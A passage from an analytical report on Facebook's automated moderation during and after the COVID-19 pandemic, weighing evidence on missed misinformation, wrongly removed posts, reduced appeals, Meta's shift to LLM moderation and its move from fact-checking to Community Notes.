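The test does not show how well SimSearchNet worked, because the adverts were new and there was no debunked original to match. It involved a harder task, recognising a false claim from its content, which Schroepfer said a month later would take time and a lot of data. But the bleach advert was not subtle, and Facebook's executives had been using bleach as an example of what they would not allow. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, told the magazine that software could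 easily have picked out any advert mentioning the coronavirus and sent it to a person. The obstacle to doing so was a shortage of people to read the adverts.

### What no fact-checker had rated

Even a perfect matching system can label only copies of something that a fact-checker has rated. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Covid-related misinformation videos spread primarily through Facebook* (2020) identified 8,105 COVID-19 videos that people shared on Facebook between October 2019 and June 2020 and that YouTube eventually removed for containing false information. Only 55 of them, less than one percent, had a fact-checker's label on Facebook. Since a program can recognise a repeated YouTube link from its address, most of the gap probably came from videos that Facebook's fact-checkers had never rated, as there were thousands of videos and only a few dozen fact-checking organisations.

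Other material escapes labels because it isn't false. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much each kind of content discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated. They showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each changed people's intention to get the vaccine. The effect depended most on how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for one's health. They used these results to predict the effect of each of 13,206 widely viewed links about vaccines, then multiplied it by the number of people who had seen the link on Facebook between January and March 2021.

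Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view than unflagged ones, but CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 percent. Flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

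The most viewed link was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The article accurately reported the death and said that the cause was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was to blame. Better copy detection would not have helped, and a "false" label would have been a mistake.

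This is strong evidence that false posts were a small part of the problem in early 2021, but it does not show that the labels were useless. Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer people, so flagged links may have had so few views partly because flagging worked. The study also covers links but not the pictures that SimSearchNet checked, and it predicts effects on vaccination intentions rather than vaccination rates. Schroepfer was speaking in the spring of 2020, before there was a vaccine, when false cures were a bigger concern.

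Removing content also had limited effects. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) compares trends before and after Facebook began its policy of removing vaccine misinformation. Facebook took down some antivaccine content, but overall engagement with such content did not fall, and what remained contained more misinformation than before. *Dynamics and triggers of misinformation on vaccines* (2025) describes the full scope of online health misinformation as uncertain, so researchers still have no reliable total to compare any of these figures with.

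### Altered copies and reworded claims

Some of the missed posts were slightly altered images of the kind Schroepfer had said SimSearchNet could detect. The Tow Center found 51 posts claiming that *The Simpsons* had shown Trump in a coffin, and more than 60 percent had no label. Most of the unlabelled ones were images or screenshots of the same original post, and they included a cropped version and one with an added sticker. Facebook had labelled two of 23 copies of a meme about a murder in Chicago. The others looked almost the same, except that they lacked a white border and some had a line crediting a Reddit forum. CNN describes at least seven unlabelled copies of a photo collage about Biden that were "virtually identical" to one Facebook had labelled.

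These pictures meet Schroepfer's own standard, which was whether two pictures are the same thing "to a person". If he meant that the system could deal with near-duplicates reliably, the examples contradict him. They are compatible with the more modest claim that it found a great many copies and missed others. None of the three examples is a health claim, but Avaaz found the same problem with posts recommending salt water as a treatment for the virus. Months after fact-checkers had debunked the idea, it found dozens of these posts, some of which had escaped detection with a cropped picture.

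A series of memes listing supposedly "mask-free" states is harder to classify. Facebook labelled the originals but missed versions in which someone had added a state, changed the order or, in one case, replaced "WY" with "Wyoming". Kathy McKeown, who studies language processing at Columbia, told CJR, "I don't think it would be so hard for these cases," and guessed that the volume of posts was part of the reason Facebook missed them. It might be reasonable to leave a version with an added state for a fact-checker, because the addition changes the claim, but Facebook should have caught the version that only spelled out "Wyoming".

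Many of the other misses fall outside what Schroepfer had claimed in May. Some users typed out the words of the salt-water picture as an ordinary post, which left no image to match. One meme credited hydroxychloroquine, an unproven drug, for Uganda's low death toll. Facebook eventually labelled or removed every copy the Tow Center found, but an article making much the same claim had more than 50,000 interactions and no label. A false claim that postal ballots needed two stamps had a label on a purple background but not on a blue one, where it received 20,000 shares. That case comes closer to what he had claimed because a reader sees the same message, but the blue version may be a new post rather than an altered copy.

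Facebook announced its tools for reworded claims on 19 November, after the Tow Center and Avaaz had published their October studies. The European follow-up came later, so its "variants" are a fair test of what Facebook announced in November. One was the claim that Kamala Harris had faked her vaccination, which had a label on an English post but none on Italian and German versions. Neither Avaaz nor the Tow Center counted altered pictures separately from reworded claims, so their overall rates cannot show what share of near-duplicate images SimSearchNet missed.

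## Reports of legitimate posts wrongly removed

The evidence that Facebook removed or labelled harmless posts by mistake comes from user complaints and the company's admissions. Researchers could use lists of debunked claims to find copies that Facebook had missed, but no such list exists for harmless posts, and removed posts no longer appear in searches. The evidence therefore shows that certain mistakes happened, but not how common they were.

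### The spam filter on 17 March 2020

On 17 March 2020, the day after Facebook announced that it was sending its contract reviewers home, users found that they could not share ordinary news articles about the coronavirus. *Facebook bug causes legitimate coronavirus posts to be marked as spam* (Paul, 2020) reported that people had received notices that articles from Axios and The Atlantic broke the site's rules. One user who tried to put a link to a Vox article about the virus in her Instagram profile got the message "link is not allowed". *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (Associated Press, 2020) reported that stories about school closings were also blocked.

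Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, tweeted that the removals could be the start of machine learning "going nuts with less human oversight", according to Gizmodo's *Automated Facebook Anti-Spam System Goes Hog Wild, Blocks Links Including Covid-19 Info*. Guy Rosen replied that the cause was "a bug in an anti-spam system" and had nothing to do with changes in the workforce. He explained that an automated system for removing links to abusive websites had also removed many other posts on all kinds of topics. Later that evening he said Facebook had restored them all, though some users replied that theirs were still blocked. Zuckerberg also denied a connection with the staffing change and called the filter "a completely separate system", according to Central Florida Public Media's *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators*.

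Facebook accepted that the posts were legitimate, so the removals were false positives. The cause is less certain. Stamos had little evidence beyond the timing, and he raised the idea only as a possibility. One day is also very little time for software to get worse because it lacks human decisions to learn from. Rosen was in a much better position to know, but he had a reason to reassure people, and his tweets gave no details that an outsider could check. Even if he was right about the cause, a staff shortage may have affected how soon someone noticed the fault. Rosen did not say how many posts were removed.

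The fault says little about the accuracy of SimSearchNet, because the spam filter judged links, not pictures.

### Volunteers who sewed masks

In early April, Facebook's ban on mask sales affected people who were giving masks away. In the New York Times story *Facebook hampers do-it-yourself mask efforts*, Isaac reported complaints from sewing groups in Pennsylvania, Illinois and California. Facebook had threatened to stop their organisers from posting or commenting, and to delete the groups.

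One of them, Sew Face Masks Philadelphia, had almost 4,000 volunteers. WHYY's *Philly volunteers sewing free face masks keep up with demand* quotes a post Facebook flagged in the group, in which a member offered three containers of fabric that "might be able to be used for gowns or masks" and would leave it in the front yard for anyone who wanted it. Facebook warned the group's administrators that they had posted or approved content that broke its rules, and that it might disable the group if this continued. Nicole Jochym, a medical student who helped create the group, said she understood why Facebook was cracking down on profiteers, but she could not tell how close the group was to a ban because the company does not disclose how many violations lead to one.

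Facebook apologised, saying its automated systems for stopping sales of medical masks had "inadvertently blocked some efforts to donate supplies". This is stronger evidence against pandemic automation than the spam fault, because the company itself blamed software it had set up for the crisis.

It did not say what had triggered the warnings. Volunteers believed that the words "mask" and "3-D" could trigger them, and some started writing "face coverings" instead. The member in Philadelphia was offering fabric, so the wording of the post is more likely to have triggered the warning than a picture of a mask. If so, the mistake did not come from the image matching for adverts that Facebook described in May, although both systems enforced the same ban.

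The filter also missed some real sellers. The Washington Post's *The Technology 202* reported that a page with more than 1,200 followers was selling N95 masks on Facebook at the beginning of April. A stricter filter might have caught that page, but it would probably have blocked more volunteers too.

In May, Zuckerberg said that fraud and honest help could be hard to tell apart. That is fair for a post from someone selling homemade masks at cost, since a reviewer would need to know the price and something about the seller. It is a weaker excuse for flagging a post that offered free fabric, because anyone who read it could see that nobody was selling anything.

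Facebook dealt with part of the problem by changing the rule. EcommerceBytes' *Facebook Now Allowing Sellers to List Non-Medical Face Masks* (2020) reports that in June the company allowed people to advertise and sell non-medical masks, including handmade ones, but kept the ban on surgical and N95 masks. Its software then no longer had to distinguish a gift of cloth masks from a sale.

### Fewer reviewers and fewer appeals

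Facebook had warned only of more mistakes in general, but YouTube said that it might remove more videos, including some that broke no rules.

The effect at Facebook varied by category. Instagram's actions against suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.3 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 275,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo, and Facebook's actions against violent and graphic content fell from 25.4 million to 15.1 million. Rosen explained in the August enforcement report that Facebook relied heavily on people to review suicide and self-injury content and had acted on less of it because it had fewer reviewers. The shortage of reviewers probably left more harmful posts up in such categories.

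By contrast, the number of pieces of hate speech Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second. Rosen attributed the increase to better automation in languages including English, Spanish and Burmese. If, for example, 5 percent of these actions were mistakes in both quarters, the number of mistakes would have risen from 480,000 to more than 1.1 million without the software becoming less accurate.

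Normally appeals would have revealed some of those mistakes. A user who thinks Facebook has wrongly removed a post can ask for a second review, and Facebook restores the post if the reviewer agrees. The company publishes the number of appeals and restored posts. But in the spring of 2020, as Zuckerberg explained on the Facebook call, it gave first reviews of severe reports priority over second reviews of other content. It also could not always offer appeals. Users could still register their disagreement, and Facebook said it looked at many of these complaints and restored posts where appropriate.

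As a result, the number of appeals fell sharply for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people lose a harmless post and 300 of them would win an appeal. If the company reviews all 300 appeals, it will count 300 mistakes, but if it reviews only 30, it may count only 30. Even in normal times, appeals are an imperfect measure of mistakes because many people don't appeal. The report's appeal figures also could not have shown how many warning labels were wrong, because misinformation was not among the policy areas it covered.

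### How matching multiplies a mistake

If a human reviewer wrongly judges that an image breaks the rules, matching software can repeat the error on every copy. The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its content decisions, examined an example unrelated to COVID-19 in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

A reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed copies of it from Facebook. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals, or 98 percent. The appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later and stayed there until the Board took up the case. Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but did not allow it to publish the figure.

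The software had matched the pictures correctly, so its precision as a copy detector could have been 100 percent while every removal was wrong. Meeting Schroepfer's demand for "very high accuracy" in matching would not have prevented the wrong removals, because the error was in the original judgement. Similarly, each fact-check produced so many labels that one bad rating could have put warnings on thousands of harmless posts.

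Appeals also matter to a matching system, because without the 210 successful ones, Meta would have had much less reason to suspect the cartoon. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said it expected more of its teams to adopt a "circuit breaker" that pauses a match after a small number of successful appeals. It declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the rates would be misleading because a later step may correct an earlier mistake.

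### Meta's later view of its pandemic moderation

Carrier Management (2024) reports that in December 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told reporters that the company had been too strict during the pandemic and had removed some content by mistake. SAN's *Meta executive admits to over-moderating COVID-19, election content* quotes him as saying that nobody had known how the pandemic would unfold but that, with hindsight, "we feel that we overdid it a bit".

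This is a significant admission, but it covers two problems. A rule may be too strict, or a reviewer or program may apply a reasonable rule to the wrong post. Clegg's remark about hindsight concerns overly strict rules. The Washington Examiner's *Meta says it ‘overdid it a bit’* reported that he also addressed misapplied rules, saying Meta's error rates were "still too high", but he was speaking about 2024. Neither remark gives an error rate for 2020 or singles out image matching. In August 2024, Zuckerberg told a congressional committee that pressure from the Biden administration influenced the company's pandemic rules. That administration took office in January 2021, after Schroepfer had made all the statements discussed here.

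Meta has since automated more of its moderation. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years to find and remove serious violations, such as scams. It would also use fewer outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The new tools use large language models, which can assess a post without comparing it with a stored original.

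By June these models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Human reviewers still usually handled appeals. Meta aimed to replace more than 90 percent of human review for some types of content by the end of the year, as The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also reported.

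Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the change had been "a mess". They complained that the software missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often took down posts that broke no rules, and that users found it harder than before to get a mistake corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations.

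Unlike Schroepfer's 2020 statements, that reply addresses both wrong decisions and missed posts. But its figures only compare the systems with people. If people wrongly removed ten posts in every hundred, systems that made 13 percent fewer mistakes would still wrongly remove almost nine. The figures are also averages, so the employees could be right about nuanced posts or particular languages even if the systems do better than people overall.

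### The loss of fact-checkers' ratings

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Until then, according to Poynter (2025), the company used AI to "fan out" fact-checks by searching for similar claims and attaching the original fact-check to them. This was essentially the same process Schroepfer had described in 2020.

Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, in which users write short corrections that appear only if people with different political views agree they are useful. After about a year and a half, the US system had 1.4 million contributors and had produced more than 50,000 notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to company figures cited in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). That is about one note for every 28 contributors. The total can't be compared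 directly with Facebook's label counts from 2020 because most of those labels were copies made by software.

The notes seldom cover the posts that fact-checkers would have rated. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3 percent had a note, compared with 20.5 percent for the similar programme on X, formerly Twitter. One of the posts without a note made a false claim about children's vaccines. Meta answered that notes now label twice as many posts on a given day as the old US programme did, and that its system is newer than X's. Both findings may be correct, since volunteers can write many notes about other things. The sample comes from a single fact-checker, but it suggests that notes may miss many false health claims.

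Outside the United States, fact-checkers still supply ratings in some places. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where they might replace fact-checking. The Oversight Board urged Meta to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026) reports that fact-checking officially continues in those countries for now.

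Without new ratings from fact-checkers, a system like SimSearchNet will make fewer false positives, but only because it has fewer images to look for. New hoaxes will circulate without a label, however well it matches images. Software could copy a volunteer's note to altered versions of a picture, as it once copied a fact-checker's rating. But it would spread corrections only for posts that volunteers had chosen and agreed on, and in AFP's sample those posts included very few of the claims that professionals had found false.
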